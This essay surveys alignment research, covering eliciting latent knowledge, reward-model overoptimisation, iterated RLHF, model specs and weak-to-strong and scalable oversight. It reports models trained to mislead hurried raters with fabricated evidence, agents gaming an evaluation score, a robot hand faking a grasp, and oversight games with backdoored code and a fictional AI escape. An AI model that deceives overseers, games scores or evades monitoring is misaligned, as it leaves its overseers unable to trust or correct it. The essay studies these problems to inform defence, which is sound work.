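In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which published the thought experiment, held a contest for solutions. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. A proposal could win by getting past the counterexamples already listed, without solving the problem. The judges described a counterexample to each of the main kinds of proposal, though some of these were identical or very close to ones in the original write-up.

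One winning idea was to require the reporter's answers to change gradually. For example, a thief might raise a false screen in front of the camera in a series of thefts, taking one second the first time, half a second the next, and so on. By the tenth theft, the screen goes up between two frames, so nobody can see it happen. The direct translator gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth thefts, but the human simulator reports nine thefts and then a safe diamond, so a penalty on sudden changes should penalize the simulator.

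To apply the penalty, developers need to know which situations are similar, and the natural way to judge this is to compare the predictor's internal states. But a predictor might store its world model as something like a list of sentences, where adding "not" barely changes the state but greatly changes what it represents. An honest reporter would then have to change its answers suddenly too.

In another winning idea, developers would train a series of predictors, each slightly more capable than the last, with a reporter for each. They would penalise only the difference between each reporter and the one before it. With the made-up numbers above, the first reporter is a direct translator 20 pages long. Updating it for the next predictor might take two more pages, while switching to a human simulator would take 100. If every update is that small, the direct translator can grow to 300 pages without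 the switch ever being worthwhile. The Alignment Research Center notes that many machine learning researchers similarly believe that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest, because preserving honesty takes only small updates.

The chain can break if a predictor acquires a new way of predicting. The centre's example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by simple rules. A predictor could calculate each cell separately, or it could follow gliders, patterns that travel across the grid. There may be no halfway point between these methods. A predictor might start to use gliders by averaging the two forecasts and giving the glider forecast very little weight. The new method would barely affect the predictions at first, but a direct translator would already need a whole new dictionary for it. If that dictionary takes 150 pages, adding a human simulator takes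 fewer pages.

This reporter could answer correctly about whatever the predictor still represents in the old way, and predict what a person would say about the rest. Its owner might find it reliable for years on familiar kinds of theft, then get wrong answers about a kind the predictor handles by the new method. A small gain in capability can therefore bring a large change in ontology, though nobody has shown how often this happens in real systems.

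### What the impossibility theorem rules out

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves a theorem about part of the SmartVault problem. The paper assumes that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables, and that every question clearly refers to one of them. These assumptions exclude ontology mismatch, so the failures the paper describes can come from the capability gap alone.

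It represents the situation with a causal influence diagram, a network of variables in which arrows show what affects what. The variables are facts about the environment, the system's decisions, and the rewards used in training. In the main example, a weather reporter receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, along with a question about the weather. Sunshine affects the measurements, but nobody measures it. The developers can reward an answer about sunshine only on the basis of what they can observe, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the reward.

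The theorem concerns robustly capable agents, meaning agents that choose the best possible policy for their goal under every change in circumstances being considered. Suppose the wind gauge jams and always reads zero. An agent whose goal is to be right about the actual wind will stop relying on the gauge and estimate the wind from the other measurements and from how windy it usually is.

The paper defines an honest answer as the agent's own best guess. If *Y* is the variable in question, the answer *y* is honest when, for every other possible value *ŷ*,

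P_A(*Y* = *y* | what the agent observes) ≥ P_A(*Y* = *ŷ* | what the agent observes)

where P_A is the probability according to the agent's own world model. An honest answer can be wrong. A football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time will occasionally make an honest mistake. The definition also permits answers that leave out a lot. If the SmartVault's predictor gave a 60% chance that the diamond was safe and a 40% chance that it wasn't, "safe" would count as honest, though the owner would surely want to hear about the 40%.

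To see how the proof works, call the true answer *Y*, the answer the evaluator believes *E*, and the agent's answer *D*. In simplified form, there are two goals the agent could have:

- truth: one point if *D* = *Y*
- agreement: one point if *D* = *E*

If the evaluator is always right during training, *E* and *Y* are the same there, so both goals reward the same answers. An agent that pursues agreement with the evaluator perfectly in every environment therefore also gets the best possible training score for truth. A training method that may produce any agent with that score may produce this one. In an environment where the evaluator is wrong, this agent gives the evaluator's answer. The paper calls the agent an evaluation simulator, since the evaluator could be a machine instead of a person.

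Suppose the developers check answers about wind against the gauge, which works throughout training and then jams at zero. On a windy day after that, an agent that aims to tell the truth reports wind, while an agent that aims to agree with the developers reports none, because they still trust the gauge. The training labels were all correct, but they couldn't distinguish the two agents, because both would have given the same answers while the gauge worked.

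If the gauge had jammed during training, the result would be worse. An agent that could predict the developers' mistakes would get a perfect score only by repeating them, and the paper proves that every robustly capable agent would then be an evaluation simulator. Random slips that the agent can't predict needn't have this effect. Christiano and colleagues were less worried about labelling errors, because they expected that any method able to produce a direct translator from perfect labels would probably tolerate a few mistakes. The two positions are compatible, because the proof is about agents with a perfect score, and a real system that scored slightly lower could still be honest.

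According to the theorem, developers can't be sure of getting an honest system, even with perfect feedback, if they choose it only by how well its answers score in training and the evaluator would make mistakes somewhere outside training. The theorem doesn't imply that they will get a dishonest system, or even that they probably will.

The theorem depends heavily on the condition that training is indifferent between robustly capable agents, which the paper defines to mean that, for all the developers know, training could produce any of them. This comes close to restating the premise, because developers who can't rule out an evaluation simulator can't be certain of honesty. The theorem's contribution is to show that perfect labels don't remove the uncertainty.

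The theorem leaves several approaches open. A complexity penalty isn't indifferent, so the theorem wouldn't apply if a developer could prove that honest reporters were simpler. It also might not apply if a developer used the system's internals to decide what to reward, provided that probes (simple classifiers that detect a concept in a model's activations) keep their meaning as the model changes. Developers could also settle for a method that usually works. The paper offers no solution, and its limitations section raises the issue of what honesty would mean for a question about something that has no counterpart in the system's world model.

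### Whether honesty spreads in practice

Christiano and colleagues themselves thought it plausible that training on easy questions would be enough. The predictor has to model what is going on to make its predictions, so the most natural way for a reporter to answer may be to translate that model into words. They describe this as one of the main hopes of people who expect alignment to work out in practice. They also expected significant theoretical progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards understanding why the problem is hard.

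The practical hope is difficult to test, because researchers can't mark answers that nobody can check. They have to find questions that they can answer themselves but that a model answers falsely or not at all. (Weak-to-strong training, where a less capable overseer's labels train a more capable model, is another way to imitate the gap.)

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses two censored Qwen models, which are language models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The researchers trained them further on conversations meant to encourage honesty. In some, a user asks whether the assistant's last answer was honest, and the assistant admits the truth. For comparison, they also trained the models on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers not designed to encourage honesty. Training on Alpaca produced high honesty scores too, and the researchers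 suggest that ordinary chat data may encourage honesty.

Another result points to a less encouraging explanation. When the researchers trained the models on a version of Alpaca made with DeepSeek, another Chinese model, the scores were about the same as without extra training. They think the original data may have given the models non-Chinese values. If so, the training may have changed which views the models express without making them more likely to report what they already represented.

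*Spilling the Beans* (2025) aims for wider generalization, from admitting factual errors to reporting hidden objectives. In the training examples, a model gives a correct or incorrect answer to a high-school question it knows how to answer. The user then asks something like "Is your last response correct?" and the model truthfully says whether it was. The researchers drew the follow-up question from a list of 16 to 19 phrasings and tried adding instructions, such as to value honesty above all else.

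The training data has the same ambiguity as the SmartVault's. A person with a textbook could check every one of those high-school answers. The examples would therefore fit a model that learned to admit anything false, but also one that learned to admit only what the user could discover was false. Tests with hidden objectives can help distinguish the two, if the researchers know the objective and the model's overseer in the test has no way to discover it.

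*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) provides test models that withhold information a weaker overseer would be unlikely to discover. Researchers can use them to measure whether a method gets the models to reveal that information.

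## Reward models and written rules that must be renewed as the model improves

A problem like the SmartVault's arises whenever a developer trains a language model on human ratings. The reward model learns from people's comparisons of answers written by an early version of the language model. Training then pushes the language model towards kinds of answers that nobody has compared, and the reward model's scores become less reliable.

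### How a reward model goes out of date

Suppose raters like thorough answers up to about 400 words and find longer ones tedious. The early model writes between 100 and 300 words, so the longer answer in each pair usually wins. A reward model that gave one point per 100 words would predict these choices very well. During reinforcement learning, the language model would score better by writing more, and might end up writing 800 words. The reward model would give that answer 8 points, although the raters would have preferred one of 300 words. None of the ratings were wrong, but they fit "longer is better" as well as "longer is better up to 400 words", just as the labels on the red cubes fitted several rewards.

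Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, put this in general terms. Let π¹ be the initial language model and πⁱ the model at a later step of training. The developer looks for the reward model parameters with the lowest average error on pairs of answers from π¹. Call the best possible ones θ°. The parameters that would work best on answers from πⁱ, written θ\*, are usually different, so

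*L*ᵢ(θ°) ≥ *L*ᵢ(θ\*)

where *L*ᵢ is the average error on pairs from πⁱ. The two sides are equal at the first step of training but typically not afterwards. More ratings of the initial model's answers won't close the gap, because θ° is already what the developer would get from an unlimited number of them.

The argument assumes that no choice of parameters makes the reward model match human preferences exactly. If one did, developers would find it with unlimited ratings, because a language model gives every possible answer some tiny probability, so raters would eventually see an 800-word answer. Developers have neither a perfect reward model nor unlimited ratings.

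### Measuring the damage

Measuring how far a reward model has gone wrong takes many human ratings, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. They treated the scores of this "gold" model as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a GPT-3 language model against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

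They did this in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-*n* sampling, in which the language model writes *n* answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. To measure how far the optimised model had moved from the initial one, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which de Blanc used to compare his corridors, but with natural logarithms. For best-of-*n* it equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gold scores well:

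- Best-of-*n*: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)
- Reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

α represents the initial benefit of optimisation, and β the harm that builds up as the model moves away. Both depend on the proxy. The table below works through best-of-*n* with made-up values, α = 1 and β = 0.25. Gao and colleagues found no formula that fitted the proxy scores well, but those scores flattened much less, so the table keeps α = 1 and lowers β to 0.05 for them.

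| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.11 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 4.02 | 1.80 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.14 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 2.66 | 0.66 |

Choosing from 1,000 answers instead of 150 raises the proxy score by 18% but lowers the gold score by about 5%. Choosing from 60,000 answers gives a worse result than choosing from ten. A developer who saw only the proxy scores would think training was going well.

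The formula for reinforcement learning also has a peak. For any α and β, the gold score returns to its starting value when *d* is about 2.7 times the value at which the score peaked.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then tested its predictions on up to 60,000. They also found that larger proxies had a smaller β. Many developers add a penalty for moving away from the initial model, but in this experiment the penalty had about the same effect as stopping early and didn't improve the gold score at any given distance.

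More encouragingly, the more capable of two language models didn't exploit the proxy any faster. The model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same. But this compares only two sizes, and both models were far weaker than current ones. Gao and colleagues warn that their formulas may stop working once models can deliberately manipulate the reward model.

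Some training methods skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly to fit people's comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula fits these methods too, so overoptimization still occurs without a separate reward model.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies based on models with 0.6 to 4 billion. It found that performance grows roughly in proportion to

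√min(log *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence the developer allows. Once *K* is larger than log *M*, allowing more movement doesn't help. If we ignore the constants, a developer who wants to make use of twice the divergence has to square the number of comparisons, for example from 1,000 to a million. That is a strong reason to collect ratings where the model is now instead of piling up more from where it started.

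### Asking for fresh ratings

A developer can re-specify periodically by pausing training, having people compare the new model's answers, and fitting a new reward model before resuming. In the example above, raters would see a 600-word answer beside a 300-word one and choose the shorter. Anthropic described using repeated rounds of this process in 2022. Meta collected comparisons in weekly batches for its Llama 2 chat models in 2023, using recent versions of the model to write the answers.

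Gao and colleagues worked out how much this should help. If the developer covers a total distance *d* in *k* equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score is

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d* + β log *k*)

The rounds add β*d* log *k* to the score, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances from each round can be added together. Even then, new rounds don't recover the loss from random noise in the proxy, which affects α.

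Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Their language model had 410 million parameters, and their proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the ratings. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 instructions.

Renewing the ratings helped a lot. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200, but by the fourth round it stayed positive even at high divergence. Most methods improved little after the third round, and every method Wolf and colleagues tried still showed a little overoptimisation after the fourth. Some slowdown is expected, because log *k* grows more slowly with each extra round.

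Reward models trained on ratings from every round did better than those trained only on ratings from the latest round, so a developer should add new corrections to the old ones instead of replacing them.

### When earlier training gets in the way

Wolf and colleagues also compared different starting points for each round. They could reset the language model to its initial version and train it against the new reward model, or continue from the version produced by the previous round.

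Restarting each round from the original model was the most reliable method. When training continued from the latest version, the model overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth, even though each round used a new reward model. Starting each round from a weighted average of the previous round's starting and finishing parameters gave steady improvement, but the worst runs still didn't recover.

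Wolf and colleagues think the continued model failed because long training had reduced the variety of its answers. This makes sense, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model sometimes produces. If a model almost always writes 800 words, it rarely produces a short answer for the new reward model to score highly, so it may learn little even when the correction is right.

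A developer who starts again removes the model's bad habits from earlier rounds, but also loses everything useful it learned in them. These were small models, and the problem could be milder in larger ones. The compromise did work better with the larger reward model.

The experiment doesn't show whether a successful correction erases an old habit or only hides it. Two models could both give short answers after retraining, even if one had lost the tendency to ramble and the other only suppressed it on the kinds of question that raters had seen. A developer could briefly train both on a few long answers and see which started rambling again faster. A hidden habit might also return on an unfamiliar question, and the developer would have to correct it again.

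### Updating a reward model without new ratings

Fresh ratings are slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to get more out of the old ones. Ackermann and colleagues keep the original comparisons but give more weight to those the current model would be likely to produce. The weight of a pair is

*w* = πⁱ(*a*₁) πⁱ(*a*₀) / (π¹(*a*₁) π¹(*a*₀))

where *a*₁ and *a*₀ are the two answers. If the current model is three times as likely as the initial one to write the first answer and twice as likely to write the second, the pair counts six times. Ackermann and colleagues would ideally refit the reward model every time the language model changed, but that takes too much computation, so they do it at intervals. On a summarising task and a chatbot task, their method did significantly better than standard training.

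In theory, the reweighted estimate approaches the best possible parameters for the current model as the number of ratings grows. But the weights can become very large. If a model becomes 5% more likely to choose each token (a word or piece of a word) in a 200-token answer, it becomes about 17,000 times as likely to write the whole answer. A few old comparisons could then dominate the reward model. Developers can flatten the weights to prevent this, but this makes the correction less accurate.

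Reweighting old ratings also can't add a judgement that nobody made. If the longest answer anyone rated had 300 words, the ratings contain no evidence that people dislike 800-word answers.

Other methods update the reward model during training. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) takes a reward model trained on old preferences and adapts it to the current model's answers. It reports faster training and better results on a separate test set. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), the reward model also receives the language model's internal activations, which change as the language model learns. The paper reports significant gains for little extra computation.

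*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) studies models that write critiques of answers. A second model scores the critiques, and it too becomes unreliable as the style of the critiques changes. In each training iteration, the developers first update this second model on examples that have human feedback, then use it to score critiques for the rest.

These methods may make human judgements last longer, but the judgements still have to cover whatever matters about the new answers. The methods seem best suited to use between rounds of fresh ratings. Wolf and colleagues describe such repeated rounds as widespread in industry, though the papers they cite date from 2022 or earlier.

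*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, recommends that developers watch for signs that a reward model is going out of date by tracking how its scores are distributed, how often different checkers disagree, and which answers get unusually high scores without much independent support. It also recommends testing the language model with something other than the reward model that trained it. The gold column in the table above is one such test.

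### Rewriting the rules

The survey counts written rubrics and principles as part of the reward and recommends keeping a record of each version. Some developers publish these documents. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) presented the first draft of a document describing how the company wants its models to behave, and OpenAI has revised that document repeatedly since.

One revision, in September 2025, followed the release of ChatGPT Agent, which can act in the world as well as answer questions. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added principles for agents because its models were moving beyond chat. Under these principles, an agent should act only within limits agreed with the user, minimize side effects, and tell the user about them.

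The February 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* had a section meant to cover every reason for refusing a request, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. But an agent can do damage while carrying out a request that nobody would want it to refuse. The October 2025 version gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to unsubscribe from newsletters they don't read and delete old promotional emails. An assistant that starts deleting immediately breaks the rules. It should first offer to show the user a list of the newsletters, and it should archive the promotional emails so that the user can get them back.

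A list of reasons for refusal, however complete, would not cover everything that makes an agent's behaviour acceptable. A person usually reads a chatbot's answer before anything happens and can catch a mistake before it has consequences, but an agent may act before anyone reads its output. Whether its behaviour is acceptable therefore also depends on things that matter much less in an answer, such as what it spends and whether someone can undo its actions.

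Under the new rules, the agreed limits must specify which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop to ask. They must also set a time when the agent stops until someone confirms new limits. Any other agents it uses must work within the same limits. OpenAI also warns against asking for confirmation too often, because users may start approving everything out of habit.

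A new rule in the *Model Spec* reaches a model only through training, because the document tells the model to follow the version it was trained on and to ignore earlier and later ones. That seems sensible, since otherwise anyone could paste in a fake update. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the text usually aims to be up to three months ahead of the models and that training may lag behind it. It also says that a model can behave correctly in training for unintended reasons and then go wrong in new situations. OpenAI publishes tests to find where its models and the document differ.

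Some rules become outdated because models no longer need them. The *Model Spec* used to advise models to show their working before answering difficult problems that required calculation. OpenAI says models now learn to do this through reinforcement learning. In August 2026, the company removed guidance written for models that predate its reasoning models.

OpenAI argues that even a very clever model couldn't work out all the rules from an instruction such as "be helpful and safe", because people disagree about what is helpful and safe, and intelligence doesn't settle disagreements about values. Similarly, in the carbon-14 case, the designer couldn't learn from better physics what should count as diamond. OpenAI also thinks that ambiguity does more harm as models become more capable and act more independently.

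### Rules or principles

Anthropic has moved away from detailed rules. It published a constitution for its Claude models in May 2023 and replaced it in January 2026, partly because Claude had struggled to apply the old guidelines to new situations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026). Mor, Abend and colleagues, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, describe the new one as an 84-page document that explains the reasons for its values. Anthropic wrote it mainly for Claude, whereas OpenAI writes the *Model Spec* mainly for people.

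Anthropic's new constitution for Claude keeps some fixed prohibitions, including one on helping to make biological weapons. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses the document to create training data and to rank answers during training. The document can therefore replace some human ratings.

Principles should need rewriting less often than rules. A model that understands why it shouldn't delete someone's emails without asking may also see why it shouldn't cancel their insurance, even if no rule mentions insurance. But this depends on the model understanding the principle as its writers did. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic expects human concepts to be the default because of the role of human text in Claude's training. That assumption is reasonable for present models, but an ontology shift would undermine it. If a later model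 had a different concept of harm, it could apply the same written principle differently, and nothing in the text would show that the principle needed renewing.

A narrow rule such as "Archive promotional emails instead of deleting them" has the opposite weakness. It doesn't cover insurance, but people can easily check whether a model follows it. Combining principles with fixed prohibitions, as both companies now do to some extent, seems better than using either alone.

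### Renewal needs people who can judge

In the experiments on fresh ratings, the gold model was right by definition. Gao and colleagues point out that this leaves out the difference between what people choose and what they want. They mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball when it wasn't. More ratings from the same camera angle would have rewarded the same behavior.

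New ratings would soon correct the cleaning assistant's bad advice about swimming pools, but for the pump software they might only add more approvals of faulty code. Written rules have the same limit. A user can see that an agent has deleted their emails, and OpenAI can write a rule about it, but a subtle fault in the pump software may never lead anyone to revise the rules.

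## Weaker overseers and stronger systems: what has been measured

The rater who approves faulty pump software knows what "unsafe" means but can't find the fault. To measure how often this happens, researchers need tasks where they know the right answer and the overseer doesn't. Researchers can hurry human raters, or replace them with a weaker AI model, and count the mistakes.

### Raters in a hurry

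*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) had people judge models' work under time limits. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. A rater with access to the passage had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a Python program to solve a difficult problem, and a student with programming experience had ten minutes to test it and decide whether it worked. Raters saw work from each model before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which was which.

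The researchers tried two reward models for the reading task. One learned from human judgements of similar arguments, and the other from the preferences of people comparing chatbots on a public website. For the programs, they imitated a hurried human check by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest available tests. The raters then approved many more of the wrong answers:

| Reward used in training | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
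|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly improved the accuracy of the models' answers. On the reading task, the trained model argued more consistently and made up more convincing evidence. On the programming task, its programs were harder to read, and wrong ones could still pass every test a rater thought to write. Raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they weren't being lazy.

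The raters found the reading task hard from the start. Before training, they were wrong about 41% to 43% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. With the task-specific reward model, their error rate rose to 58.5%, which is worse than chance.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that ordinary training caused this. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, they report major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking. When they fixed the bugs in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claim. In a forum version of the critique, *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*, they add that they don't doubt the general point that optimising for human approval rewards misleading people. According to a comment on the post, Wen maintains that the set-up was realistic.

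The critique concerns the training, so the raters presumably did approve those wrong answers. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that a model can exploit hurried raters, but weak evidence that standard training produces such a model. Both models had only 7 billion parameters, and current models are far more capable.

### Persuasion by current models

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested much newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on members of the public. People rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. AI moved them 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research. It also beat professional charity canvassers by 5.9 points. In a separate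 experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to AI raised the average gift by about 21p, and talking to a canvasser by about 7p.

AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Persuasion was also more closely related to the number of checkable claims in a conversation than to the number of accurate ones. People's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false.

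A developer could therefore protect overseers somewhat by limiting the length and speed of a system's explanations, but the limit removed only about 4 points of a roughly 14-point effect. Choosing knowledgeable overseers might also help a little, since AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less.

Unlike someone discussing a policy, an overseer checking code can run the code. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that after five to ten months, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is reassuring about public opinion, but a developer may train on an overseer's approval, or an agent may act on it, long before the overseer reconsiders.

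### Overseers who lose practice

The capability gap can also widen because the overseer gets worse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* applies one of Bainbridge's 1983 "ironies of automation" to AI agents. As a machine does more of the work, its operators get less practice, so they are least prepared when they have to intervene.

The paper gathers evidence that this is starting to happen. Experienced developers who supervise coding agents tend to assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests. Anyone who made the second assumption would have accepted the misleading programs in the 2024 experiment. People who learn a task with an agent's help may never develop the skill to supervise the agent.

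The paper recommends building pauses into the agent's work, rotating overseers before they tire, and giving people ways to maintain their skills. It reviews existing studies without taking new measurements, so it doesn't establish how quickly an overseer's accuracy falls. If the decline is substantial, a developer who tested overseers only when they started would overestimate their accuracy a year later.

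### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Nobody can yet test how people would supervise a system far more capable than they are. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied an analogy at OpenAI in which a small language model takes the part of the human overseer and a large one takes the part of the superhuman system. They:

1. trained the small model on correct labels, then had it label new examples
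2. trained the large model on those labels, mistakes included
3. trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision

The performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how much of the large model's advantage survives the poor supervision:

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Suppose the small model gets 60% of test questions right, the large model trained on the small model's labels gets 75%, and the large model trained on correct labels gets 90%. The PGR is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5. It would be 0 if the large model trained on the small model's labels only matched the small model, and 1 if it did as well as the one trained on correct labels.

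A student model can outperform its supervisor because it may already have the right concept. A model that can write complicated code probably represents whether the code does what the user asked, so the supervisor's labels only have to identify a concept the model already has. But the model could also learn to predict the supervisor's labels, including the errors, much as a human simulator would.

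The results varied a great deal by task:

| Task | Share of the gap recovered | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Over 20% with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the gap was small | Passing labels up through two models of intermediate size |
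| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | First training the student on the answers without their ratings |

The confidence reward let student models keep their own predictions when these conflicted with the supervisor's labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the typical share of the performance gap recovered on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%. But no method worked on every task. Results were worst for predicting people's preferences. Reward models do this job, so it is the task closest to how human corrections reach a system.

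The effect of a wider capability gap also depended on the task. For a given supervisor, larger students recovered more of the performance gap on the language benchmarks but less of it in chess. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that on an image benchmark, the share recovered fell steadily as the supervisor got weaker relative to the student.

When the gap between the student and its supervisor was large, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell as the student picked up the supervisor's mistakes, sometimes well before it had seen every example once. Stopping training at the peak would have helped, but finding the peak required the correct labels.

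Burns and colleagues give two main reasons their analogy may be too optimistic. First, future systems will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, so they could easily learn to copy human errors. The students in the experiment had no such practice at predicting small models, and larger students copied their supervisors' errors less. Second, the students had learned from human text, which probably contained many questions like the ones in the tests. A system's superhuman knowledge wouldn't appear in human text, so it may be harder to bring out. To partly check this second concern, they used an old image classifier to label pictures for models that had never seen a classification label, and these students still did much better than the classifier.

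### Nearly closing the gap, on one dataset

Later researchers have kept this set-up. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), for example, describes the same three steps and measure. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's errors that depend mainly on the supervisor and on what the training optimises. The supervisor has to generalise well and be well calibrated, meaning its confidence matches how often it is right. The student also mustn't train for too long.

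Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) compared AI agents with human researchers. Two people spent seven days improving existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a chat dataset. Claude agents then worked for five more days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97. The strong model had about 4 billion parameters and the weak one about half a billion.

The agents scored 0.97 with help that a real overseer wouldn't have. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, they had access to an evaluation server. Calculating a PGR requires correct labels, so their search relied indirectly on answers that nobody would have for a superhuman system. In a technical post on the same work, Anthropic reports that the agents gamed the score in ways the researchers hadn't anticipated, and says it now sees designing good evaluations as the main bottleneck.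 The Decoder also reports in its headline that the results vanished in production.

There is good evidence that a strong model can outperform a weak supervisor, and the methods for helping it do so have improved. There is much less evidence that a method chosen on one task will work on another where nobody can check the answers, which is where developers would need it.

### Ratings for overseers and systems

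Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimate how an overseer's chance of success changes as the gap grows. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to catch misbehaviour, and a Houdini, which tries to get away with it. Language models played both parts against one another. Each model then received two Elo ratings, the kind chess players have, one for each role. If the Guard's rating is *E*_G and the Houdini's is *E*_H, the Guard wins with probability

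*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*_H − *E*_G)/400))

Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance. If the Houdini is 400 points ahead, the Guard wins about 9% of the time.

The researchers compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers. They assume that a model too weak to understand a game won't play better if it is slightly smarter, and that above some threshold its rating in the game rises in a straight line with general ability until it plays as well as anyone can. The slope may differ between Guards and Houdinis. If it is steeper for Houdinis, oversight gets harder as both improve, even if the gap in general ability stays the same.

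They studied four games and estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points ahead in general ability:

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out through discussion which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right, without seeing the source text | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
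| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping its company | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the rest, but a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time. The Backdoor Code game is closest to the pump software, and there the Houdini's score rose faster with general capability than the overseer's did. Smarter models were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, but they were no better at hiding a working one.

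### Chains of overseers

The success rates in the table already assume that the developer uses the best possible chain of models, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next check. Every check has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances for each check. Adding a link to the chain makes each check easier but adds another chance to fail.

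Suppose the final system is 800 points above the first overseer, and that each extra point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating in either role. The best number of links then depends on which side has the advantage when both are equally capable:

| Links in the chain | Guard 400 points ahead at equal ability | Neither side ahead at equal ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 1.0% |
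| 2 | 25.0% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 33.3% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 27.0% | 0.03% |

When the game favours the overseer, a chain of four links more than triples the chance of success but still fails two times out of three. When neither side has an advantage, each extra link lowers the chance of success. A developer would therefore need to know how much a kind of checking favours the checker before deciding whether to build a chain.

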